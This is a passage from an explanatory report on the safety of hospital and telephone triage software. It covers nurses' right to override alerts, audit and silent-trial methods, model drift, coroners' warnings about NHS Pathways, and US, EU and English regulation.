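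The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have provided one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), employers could not have punished staff solely for overriding the software or solely for relying on it, and staff could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. Employers could generally still have enforced written procedures, but not a policy requiring staff to accept the software's output. That exception seems to cover the rule Beebe described. It is less clear whether it would cover a protocol like the one in Nevada, because a hospital could argue that "give fluids to patients with suspected sepsis" is an ordinary clinical procedure.

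Newsom objected that the commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac. The bill tried to avoid this by stating that the commissioner need not make the final decision on whether a worker had met the standard of care. The objection still has some force, because if a hospital said it had disciplined a nurse for poor care and not for the override, the commissioner would have to judge whether that was believable.

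AB 2575 also dealt with liability. If a nurse followed a tool's bad advice and the patient sued the hospital, the bill would have barred the hospital from arguing that the nurse's failure to override the tool broke the chain of responsibility. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* says that this would have stopped companies from making scapegoats of staff, but a company could still have presented evidence that the nurse was partly at fault.

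The California Hospital Association objected that an earlier version of AB 1979 would make hospitals legally responsible for something only the individual clinician could do, and would require them to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on software. The association later took a neutral position on the amended bill, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions backed nine AI bills that year and won seven. The two vetoed bills would both have protected health care workers.

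A right to override also depends on a clinician seeing the software's decision. Abridged's *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports a health workers' union's allegation that Kaiser screens mental health patients with an online tool without a clinician reviewing the results in real time. The union says this breaks state law, and Kaiser did not attend a public hearing on the allegations. If the union's description is right, no clinician could have corrected an urgency rating that was too low at the time. AB 1979 would apply to such a tool only if screening counts as a task reserved for licensed staff.

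Lawmakers elsewhere have made similar proposals. U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025 to protect health professionals who override AI. In Illinois, *HB4804* would put AI decision support under the control of a registered nurse.

Nurses have also negotiated protections in their contracts. Some of these give them a say in which tools the employer buys:

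- The University of California's contract, in force since November 2025, involves nurses in selecting and designing new technology, including AI (Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*).
- Kaiser's 2025 agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions brings workers' views into decisions about AI (MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*).

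Other contracts deal more directly with AI in patient care. After a strike in New York City, contracts at several hospitals in February 2026 included AI safeguards, according to AJMC (2026). The safeguards were the first of their kind at NewYork-Presbyterian (Fortune, 2026). A later contract at the system's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital has provisions to protect nurses' clinical judgement, according to NYSNA, the nurses' union. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI guardrails that autumn (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026).

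Nurses who have a say in buying a tool can prevent problems that they would otherwise have to fix later with overrides, but managers may not listen. Beebe used her union contract to request a formal discussion before UC Davis introduced the BioButton. Nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to alerts and how well the sensor worked on different body types. She says managers had few clear answers, and the pilot went ahead. Nurses also need a rule for when they disagree with an alert about a particular patient. The contract would have to state whether a nurse can depart from the protocol before a physician arrives, and whether the hospital can discipline a nurse who does so in good faith and is wrong.

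### How often an override is right

Stronger protection for overrides would also protect some bad ones. Nurses who freely reject the software's advice will reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice, and some of the patients affected will be seriously ill.

The share of overrides that prove right can be a misleading measure of how well nurses choose which alerts to override. The illustration below uses a sepsis tool that is correct for 12% of the patients it flags, the figure for Epic's first model in Michigan. The tool raises 1,000 alerts, and nurses override half of them.

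| | Nurses override at random | Nurses choose well |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 500 | 500 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | 440 | 490 |
| Patient had sepsis | 60 | 10 |
| **Share of overrides that were right** | **88%** | **98%** |

If nurses dismissed half the alerts at random, 88% of those dismissals would be correct, because most of the alerts were false. They would also dismiss the alerts for 60 patients with sepsis. A hospital that reports a high rate of correct overrides therefore needs to compare that rate with the share of alerts that are false. It should also count the seriously ill patients whose alerts staff dismissed and find out what happened to them.

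An override can also change the outcome that researchers would use to judge it. Hart's patient got dopamine instead of fluids. If she recovered, her record could not show whether fluids would have harmed her. Reviewers would need to know what the nurse saw and why the nurse objected, but clicking "dismiss" doesn't record that information.

### Asking a senior colleague

Escalation brings in someone with more authority, who preferably will reassess the patient. In Nevada, the charge nurse repeated the instruction, and the physician got involved only by overhearing the argument. A hospital can make escalation more dependable by naming a physician for the nurse to call, setting a time limit for the answer, and deciding in advance whether the disputed treatment should wait.

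Telephone services have more formal triggers for review, such as the three "not sure" answers that led Hannah Royle's call handler to consult an advisor. Neither that advisor nor the clinician who rang Muluembet Yohanes's family changed the triage decision, although both had the authority to.

Evidence about physicians who review nurses' decisions gives a rough idea of the risks of overriding the software. At the Mayo Clinic, emergency physicians chose less urgent care than the protocol recommended in about 5,200 of the consultations that Fogelson and colleagues studied. Their percentages imply that roughly 140 of those patients (2.7%) went to an emergency department within 72 hours and were not discharged home. Some may have become ill after the call, so 2.7% is not an error rate. The figure also leaves out anyone who needed emergency care but stayed at home.

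The English study by Sexton and colleagues suggests that reassessment by a clinician carries a greater risk for the sickest patients. Of every 100 patients whom the emergency department judged very urgent, the clinicians who rang back had rated about 11 more as able to wait over six hours than the call handlers had.

### Raising urgency freely, lowering it with care

One way to make overrides safer is to let nurses raise a patient's urgency but restrict them from lowering it. The guide to the Schmitt-Thompson telephone protocols takes a similar approach.

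Suppose software triages 1,000 patients and rates the urgency of 60 too low and 150 too high. Nurses spot half of each kind of error. They also wrongly raise the ratings of 40 other patients and, if the rules allow them to lower ratings, wrongly lower another 20.

| | Software alone | Nurses can change the level either way | Nurses can only raise the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriaged | 60 | 50 | 30 |
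| Overtriaged | 150 | 115 | 190 |

The restriction prevents 20 patients from being undertriaged but causes 75 more to be overtriaged. This seems worthwhile unless the department is full and too many patients are in level 2, which makes those who belong there wait longer. Letting nurses lower a level with a second clinician's agreement would prevent some of the 75 overtriage cases, if the second clinician has time to assess the patient.

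The rule also depends on the more urgent choice being the safer one. This is usually true of how soon someone sees the patient, but much less reliably true of treatment. Hart's patient needed immediate attention, but he thought the fluids in the sepsis protocol were dangerous for her. A hospital that made it hard to decline any step of an urgent protocol would have made it harder for him to refuse the fluids, even though he was not trying to make her wait.

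### Patients in the waiting room

An acuity level describes a patient at the time of triage, so someone has to notice if the patient gets worse later. A reassessment can happen after a fixed time, such as a scheduled repeat of the vital signs, or when the patient, a relative or a nurse notices a change.

A death at a veterans' hospital in Loma Linda, California, shows what can happen when a nurse triages a patient without taking vital signs, although the case did not involve triage software. A "first look" nurse assigned the patient ESI level 3 without vital signs, which the hospital's policy did not require. Two hours later, a triage nurse took the first set and recorded a rapid heart rate. The patient could not be roused. Staff moved the patient to a room, where a physician found no pulse. The family declined life-sustaining treatment, and the patient died shortly afterwards.

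The VA Office of Inspector General's *Deficiencies in Ambulatory Care Center and Emergency Department Processes* concluded that the emergency staff had followed the triage protocols. The policy was weak because it allowed a level 3 patient to wait without any measurements. The hospital then required staff to take vital signs within 10 minutes of arrival, but they did so only 65% of the time. The inspectors recommended that the hospital monitor compliance.

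Repeat measurements can reveal a change that a single set would miss. Suppose a patient arrives with a pulse of 96, a breathing rate of 18, a systolic blood pressure of 124, an oxygen saturation of 96% and a temperature of 38.2°C. These readings score 2 on NEWS2, the early warning score for adults. Two hours later they are 114, 23, 108, 95% and 38.6°C. No single reading looks extreme, but the total is now 7, which calls for an emergency response.

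Software cannot detect this change if nobody enters the second set of readings. A deterioration tool that recalculates every hour will keep using the old vital signs, so its score may look current when those readings are two hours old. Displaying the time of the last measurements would make the gap visible. A timed reminder could also put the patient on a nurse's worklist, though it would fail in the same way as the 10-minute rule if the nurse had no time to act on it.

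### Advice on when to call back

Once a patient is at home, the patient or a relative has to notice that something has changed. They need to know which signs to watch for, how quickly to act and whom to contact.

The surgical team treating Yohanes gave her this kind of advice, and her son did call. The advice failed because nobody on the calls asked about it, so the warning sign did not affect the triage. Mark Simpson, who had had chest pain for seven hours, was told more vaguely to call 999 if the pain became dramatically worse or he felt breathless. This gives no clear guidance to someone whose pain continues, or stops and returns a few weeks later at the same strength.

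Nurses usually give this advice at the end of a call, when they may already be short of time. Seven current and former Kaiser advice and triage nurses told CalMatters that managers routinely criticise staff who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, according to a version of the story in Piedmont Exedra. They said call length also counts towards monthly performance scores. Seven accounts are too few to establish how common this is across Kaiser, and the nurses spoke as their union was starting contract talks. But a nurse under that pressure has a reason not to ask the caller to repeat the instructions, even though doing so would reveal a misunderstanding.

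Some patients reconsider the triage decision themselves. In the Yorkshire study of calls to NHS 111 by Lewis and colleagues, about 4% of people advised to look after themselves or see a primary care service went to an emergency department and were admitted. The records do not show how many others should have gone but didn't.

A second call about the same problem is itself a warning, because the first advice may have been wrong or the patient may have got worse. After Sebastian Hibberd's death, the coroner proposed a fail-safe in which repeated calls would lead to a face-to-face appointment. This would bring in some children with minor illnesses and anxious parents, but it would also get a very sick child seen by a clinician when the answers to the set questions kept pointing to something less urgent.

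## Audit, monitoring and regulation

A second call or a repeat set of vital signs can catch a triage error in one patient, but it doesn't show whether the same error is happening to others. Nurses triage one patient at a time and seldom learn what happened to the people they sent to the waiting room or advised to stay at home. Finding a pattern requires comparing many triage decisions with the patients' outcomes.

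### Testing before launch

Local validation means running a tool on a hospital's own past patients before staff rely on it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, attributes most failures of predictive performance to differences between the patients in the original tests and those at the hospital using the model. Its example is the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan.

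Testing a tool on past records can make it look better than it is. If a nurse measures a breathing rate at 10.05 but enters it at 10.40, the record may show it as available at 10.05. A silent trial, such as the Boston test of Epic's second sepsis model, avoids this problem by running the tool on live patients without showing its output to staff. The tool has only the information entered so far, and the hospital can count how many alerts each nurse would have received.

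Silent trials need to be long enough to include many critically ill patients. Suppose a department sees 100 patients a day, 2% of them critically ill. In 30 days it will see 60 critically ill patients. If the tool identifies 48 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. If a fifth of the critically ill patients are over 80, the department has only 12 patients on whom to judge the tool in that age group.

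A silent trial also raises an ethical problem, because the software may flag a patient in danger whom nobody else has noticed. A hospital can have a clinician check the highest scores each day, although the trial is then no longer completely silent. Silent trials also cannot show whether staff will act on good alerts, which dispatchers in Copenhagen sometimes ignored.

An overall undertriage rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. Heerschap and colleagues tested two language-model tools, one with added rules and one without. The tool with the rules undertriaged 29.8% of all patients but 48.6% of those with injuries. The tool without them undertriaged 14.2% of injured patients, close to its overall rate. A trauma centre that looked only at the overall rates would have underestimated the difference between the tools for injured patients.

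Reviewing outputs by hand is slow, so the same team had another language model, GPT-5.2, grade the two tools on 40 cases. GPT-5.2 and the clinicians gave the same tool the higher average score, but their scores for individual cases were only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.19 (1 would mean that both ranked the cases identically). This is partly because clinicians gave the better tool nearly full marks on most cases, which left little variation to match. An automated judge may help a developer choose between two versions of a tool, but these results give little reason to trust it to identify dangerous answers.

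### Choosing which records to review

Once a tool is in use, the simplest audit is to review a random sample of records. Suppose a department puts 20,000 patients a year in levels 4 and 5, and 1% of them (200) should have been in a more urgent level. A clinician who reviews 300 of these records at random would find three undertriaged patients on average, and the chance of finding none is about 5% (0.99^300). Even if the clinician finds three, the true number for the year could plausibly be from about 40 to 580.

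Reviewing patients who later turned out to be ill is more efficient. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 patients were admitted to hospital, either on the first visit or after returning within 72 hours, and these 400 include 100 of the 200 undertriaged patients.

| 300 records chosen at random from | Undertriaged patients expected | Undertriaged patients outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 low-acuity patients | 3 | 0 |
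| The 400 patients who were admitted | 75 | 100 |

The second method finds 25 times as many errors for the same work, but it misses the 100 undertriaged patients who were never admitted to this hospital. Some recovered despite the wait. Others may have gone to a different hospital or died at home, and their cases may be the most important to learn from. The second method also can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because a quarter of the 400 patients were undertriaged, compared with 1% of all low-acuity patients. A department could review admissions and returns to learn why errors happen, and a random sample to estimate how common they are.

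Linking records between services can recover some of the missing patients. A study of NHS 111 calls in Yorkshire used records from across the region to identify which callers went to an emergency department. A hospital with only its own records cannot do this. Death registrations would add patients who died without returning to any hospital.

A computer can also compare every patient's triage level with what happened next, as the Kaiser Permanente researchers did. But their rules were unreliable for overtriage in the follow-up study, so this method is better for choosing which records a clinician should read than for deciding who made a mistake.

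Checking particular groups of patients takes the most data. Suppose 30 of the 300 randomly chosen records belong to one ethnic group, whose members are undertriaged 2% of the time, twice the usual rate. The sample still has about a 55% chance of containing no undertriaged patient from that group. The Kaiser researchers could detect a higher risk for Black patients because they had data on millions of visits. A single hospital would need to combine several years of records or pool its data with other hospitals.

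### Auditing calls

Telephone services can review calls by listening to recordings. Monthly audits of NHS Pathways calls assess skills such as probing for details, and the call handler receives feedback (NHS England, 2026).

An audit that checks whether the handler asked every question correctly and recorded every answer accurately tests how well the handler used the software. It is less likely to reveal a fault in the software, because the handler can do well even if the software omits an important question. To find that kind of fault, an auditor needs to judge how urgent the call was before seeing the disposition, and then compare the two. In the Danish study of out-of-hours calls, physicians assessed the recordings for undertriage, and services could do the same with fewer calls.

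Most calls are not dangerous, so a random sample of recordings, like a random sample of records, will include few that are. To hear more calls in which the first advice might have been wrong, services could add calls from people who rang again within a few days or later needed an ambulance.

### How a working model gets worse

A model's error rate can rise even if nobody has changed the model. This is called drift, and it happens when the model's inputs no longer relate to illness as they did in the training data.

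One cause is a change in the patients. For example, COVID-19 increased the number of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, which was trained on data from patients who did not have the disease.

A change in how a hospital codes complaints can also cause errors. Suppose the hospital replaces "shortness of breath" on its menu with "breathing difficulty", which the model does not recognise. In the earlier worked example, shortness of breath added 0.9 percentage points to the patient's risk. Without it, a patient whose risk should be 5.5% would be scored at 4.6%, below the 5% threshold for level 2. The patient would wait with the level 3 patients, and the nurse's screen would show no sign of a fault.

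Changes in medical practice are harder to spot. If doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, a model can learn to raise the score whenever the test is ordered. If the department then starts ordering the test for everyone with a fever, the order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis, but the model still raises the score and causes more false alarms.

Hospitals can watch for drift by tracking daily the number of missing values, the number of unrecognised complaints and the share of patients at each triage level. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate. Measuring errors directly takes longer. In a department with two critically ill patients a day, it would take more than two months to tell whether a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% was more than chance.

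Planned updates also make old measurements a less reliable guide to the current software. NHS England typically releases a new version of Pathways every 12 weeks, and staff must complete training on each one. The study that compared Pathways call handlers with clinicians used calls that ended in October 2020. At one release every 12 weeks, there would have been more than 25 since then, so the current version may not have the same error rates.

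### Why feedback is incomplete

A model that helps patients can appear to be getting worse, an effect called the treatment paradox. Suppose a deterioration tool raises 500 alerts a month, 100 of them for patients who would deteriorate without help. At first staff respond too slowly to help, so all 100 patients deteriorate and the tool's measured positive predictive value is 20%. Staff then learn to respond faster and prevent 40 of the 100 deteriorations. Only 60 alerts now count as correct, and the measured value falls to 12%, although the tool is as accurate as before and more useful.

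The hospital could avoid some of this confusion by recording what staff did after each alert. It could also hide a random share of alerts, as the Copenhagen researchers did, to see what happens without them. That would measure the alerts' effect much more clearly, but it is hard to justify once staff have good evidence that the alerts prevent harm.

Incident reports could provide details that routine data lacks, but staff do not file enough of them. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, an investigation of hospital prescribing software in England, found that formal reporting does not reliably capture safety problems with the software. Staff often share these problems through informal networks, so a hospital outside those networks may not hear of a fault already known to another hospital.

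England's national incident system has a category for digital technology, including AI, and work is under way to improve how it records such incidents. But the person filing the report has to recognise that software was involved. A nurse who finds a patient collapsed in the waiting room is likely to report a delay in treatment, and may have no way of knowing that the model treated a missing breathing rate as normal. According to HSSIB, patient safety teams and digital safety teams may also work separately, so the people investigating the collapse may not understand the software.

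Staff also have less reason to report problems if nothing happens afterwards. In its review of patient record systems, HSSIB found that staff had few ways to raise concerns about the software and saw limited action when they did.

### From a death to a software change

Coroners can uncover errors that nobody reported, because they can compel people to give evidence and can trace a death back to a particular question or screen, but the process is slow. Muluembet Yohanes died on 25 February 2025, and the coroner's warning is dated 17 June 2026, nearly 16 months later. The NHS Pathways team formally received the case on 30 July and reviewed it the next day. NHS England replied on 17 August, 61 days after the date of the warning. The usual limit is 56 days, though coroners can extend it.

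The team that maintains the questions therefore formally received the case 520 days after the death. It may have known earlier, since London Ambulance Service told the coroner that the service had already recommended a change. If the team had agreed, a new version of the software might have followed within a few weeks. Most of the delay came before the review, and other callers were meanwhile going through the same questions.

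The table shows how the NHS responded to the concern about Yohanes's call and five others that coroners raised about Pathways.

| Concern | Change to the software | Other response |
|---|---|---|
| Green vomit in a child | Less severe pain now leads to emergency treatment | Training and posters |
| Ambulance priority for a severe allergic reaction | Priority changed before the reply to the coroner | – |
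| Warning words in the free-text box | Declined | – |
| A patient with a learning disability | None | New training |
| Blue lips in a toddler | None | Advice to 111 and 999 services |
| Vomiting after brain surgery | Declined | Review of training |

The software changed in two of the six cases, and in one of those the change came before NHS Digital replied to the coroner. The cases are not a random sample, so they do not show how often warnings lead to changes. Refusing to change the software is not always a mistake, but training is a weaker safeguard than adding a question to the software, because a call handler may not hear from a similar patient for years.

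NHS England says that a working group of regional medical directors and other staff discusses every coroner's warning it receives and looks for trends. This could help the group connect deaths in different regions that individual coroners see as unrelated. It would work better if the group also had data on similar patients who survived.

HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety* recommended that NHS England evaluate the risks of online consultation tools in general practice. NHS England agreed that an evaluation might be important but said it was not funded to carry one out directly. It planned to look for other ways to arrange one, and to improve training and its reviews of products already in use.

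### The rules in December 2026

Regulators can require someone to look for errors before a patient dies. Their rules differ in which software they cover and whom they make responsible.

| Rules | What they cover | Position in December 2026 | Who must monitor after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Decision support that counts as a device, including most time-critical alerts | In force | Mainly the manufacturer |
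| EU AI Act | AI that triages emergency patients or emergency calls | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 | The provider and the organisation using the tool |
| DCB0129, England | Health software, from the manufacturer's side | In force, under review | The manufacturer |
| DCB0160, England | Health software, from the user's side | In force, under review | The NHS or care organisation using it |

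#### The FDA's line between advice and a medical device

In the United States, decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
- It uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
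- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for its advice and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion matters most for triage. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails it, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is not. The FDA also warns that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

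The guidance lists as devices several tools like those hospitals now use, including alarms for sepsis or stroke, alerts based on hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, and an algorithm that determines whether to transfer a stroke patient. None of its 32 examples of devices is an emergency department tool that recommends an acuity level, such as TriageGO or KATE. But a nurse has only minutes to act on such a recommendation, so the same reasoning seems to apply. The guidance is not legally binding, and whether a particular product is a device depends on its details.

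Software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. Whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, so OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment may affect whether ChatGPT Health counts as one.

Software that falls outside the definition of a device does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Device manufacturers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These rules do not require hospitals to measure how many critically ill patients a tool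 misses, so local testing is largely up to each hospital.

#### How many US hospitals test their models

Most hospitals say they do at least some testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the US government's health technology office (ONC), gives these figures for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

| | At least some models | All or most models |
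|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% |

The shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models had risen since 2023, when they were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The right-hand column is more useful for judging safety, because a hospital counted in the middle column could have tested a model that predicts missed appointments but not its sepsis alert.

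The hospitals described their own practices, and only about half of those invited took part. "Tested" could mean a long silent trial or a quick look at a few records. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested any model for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias. These answers are worrying because the person responding was usually the one who knew most about the hospital's technology. About three-quarters of hospitals made more than one group or person responsible for evaluation, which adds expertise but also makes it easier for each to assume that another has done the work.

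Small and rural hospitals were less likely to test their models. Hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. A hospital that buys a model because it lacks those skills may therefore be the least able to tell whether the model suits its patients.

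The survey's questions about testing covered only predictive models, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. About a third used chatbots for patients, and a third used AI to summarise records for nursing handovers. A summary that omits a recent operation could cause a triage error even though it doesn't recommend a triage level.

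#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and its list of these includes emergency patient triage. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* to help organisations interpret the list. The high-risk examples on the Commission's *Essential Services* page include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, chatbots that assess the urgency of a mental health crisis, and software that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening illness, much like the system in Copenhagen. Software that only transcribes the call is not classed as high-risk.

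According to *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a hospital cannot avoid the EU's high-risk AI category by having a clinician review a triage tool's output. If the tool is also a medical device, its maker has to comply with both the AI rules and the medical device rules. Appointment software is excluded, so a voice agent like the one at Duke's cancer centre might fall outside the category if it only booked appointments, but not if it also identified emergencies. The guidelines are still a draft and not binding.

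The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for emergency triage tools, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they start on 2 August 2028.

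Tools on the market before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. The exemption avoids forcing hospitals to switch off tools they depend on, but it could give some suppliers a reason not to update a model that drift has made less accurate. Fixed question protocols may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

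Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk tool, usually its developer, must have a quality management system and collect information on how the tool performs after sale. CPME (2025), which represents European doctors, explains that the organisation using the tool, such as a hospital, must also monitor its operation and make sure that staff use it correctly and oversee it.

#### England's safety standards

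In England, two standards cover health software, whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both groups must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees the risk assessment. They must also keep a hazard log of what could go wrong and how they have reduced the risk, and write a safety case setting out the evidence that the system is safe. These duties continue after launch, so a hospital that extends a triage tool from adults to children should assess the risks again.

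NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that, for now, health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the standards. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, however, tells developers that compliance is legally required. Parliament has since created powers to make compliance compulsory and to extend the duty to technology suppliers, and NHS England is likely to use these powers for the next versions of the standards.

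The current versions of NHS England's digital clinical safety standards date from 2018. NHS England began reviewing them in December 2024 (Digital Health, *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, 2024) and held 11 focus groups in 2025. Participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but said the standards lacked rules for AI and needed to strengthen monitoring of software after launch. NHS England had planned to publish new versions by autumn 2026, but the public consultation did not close until 11 September (NHS England, *Clinical Risk Management*).

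Many organisations do not follow the existing versions. Researchers used freedom of information requests to ask NHS trusts and regional planning boards about 14,848 digital technologies in use. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, 70% had no documented safety assurance and 17% were fully assured. The count covers all kinds of digital technology, so the figures for triage tools could be higher or lower. Without the documentation, an organisation cannot show which risks it considered, though the product is not necessarily dangerous.

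Nobody routinely checks whether organisations comply. HSSIB has recommended that the Care Quality Commission include the standard for users in its assessments of prescribing software, and the researchers want the commission to regulate digital safety more widely. Inspections would help only if hospitals had people to do the work. The 211 organisations that responded had the equivalent of about one full-time clinical safety officer each, for roughly 70 technologies, and many of those officers also had another job.
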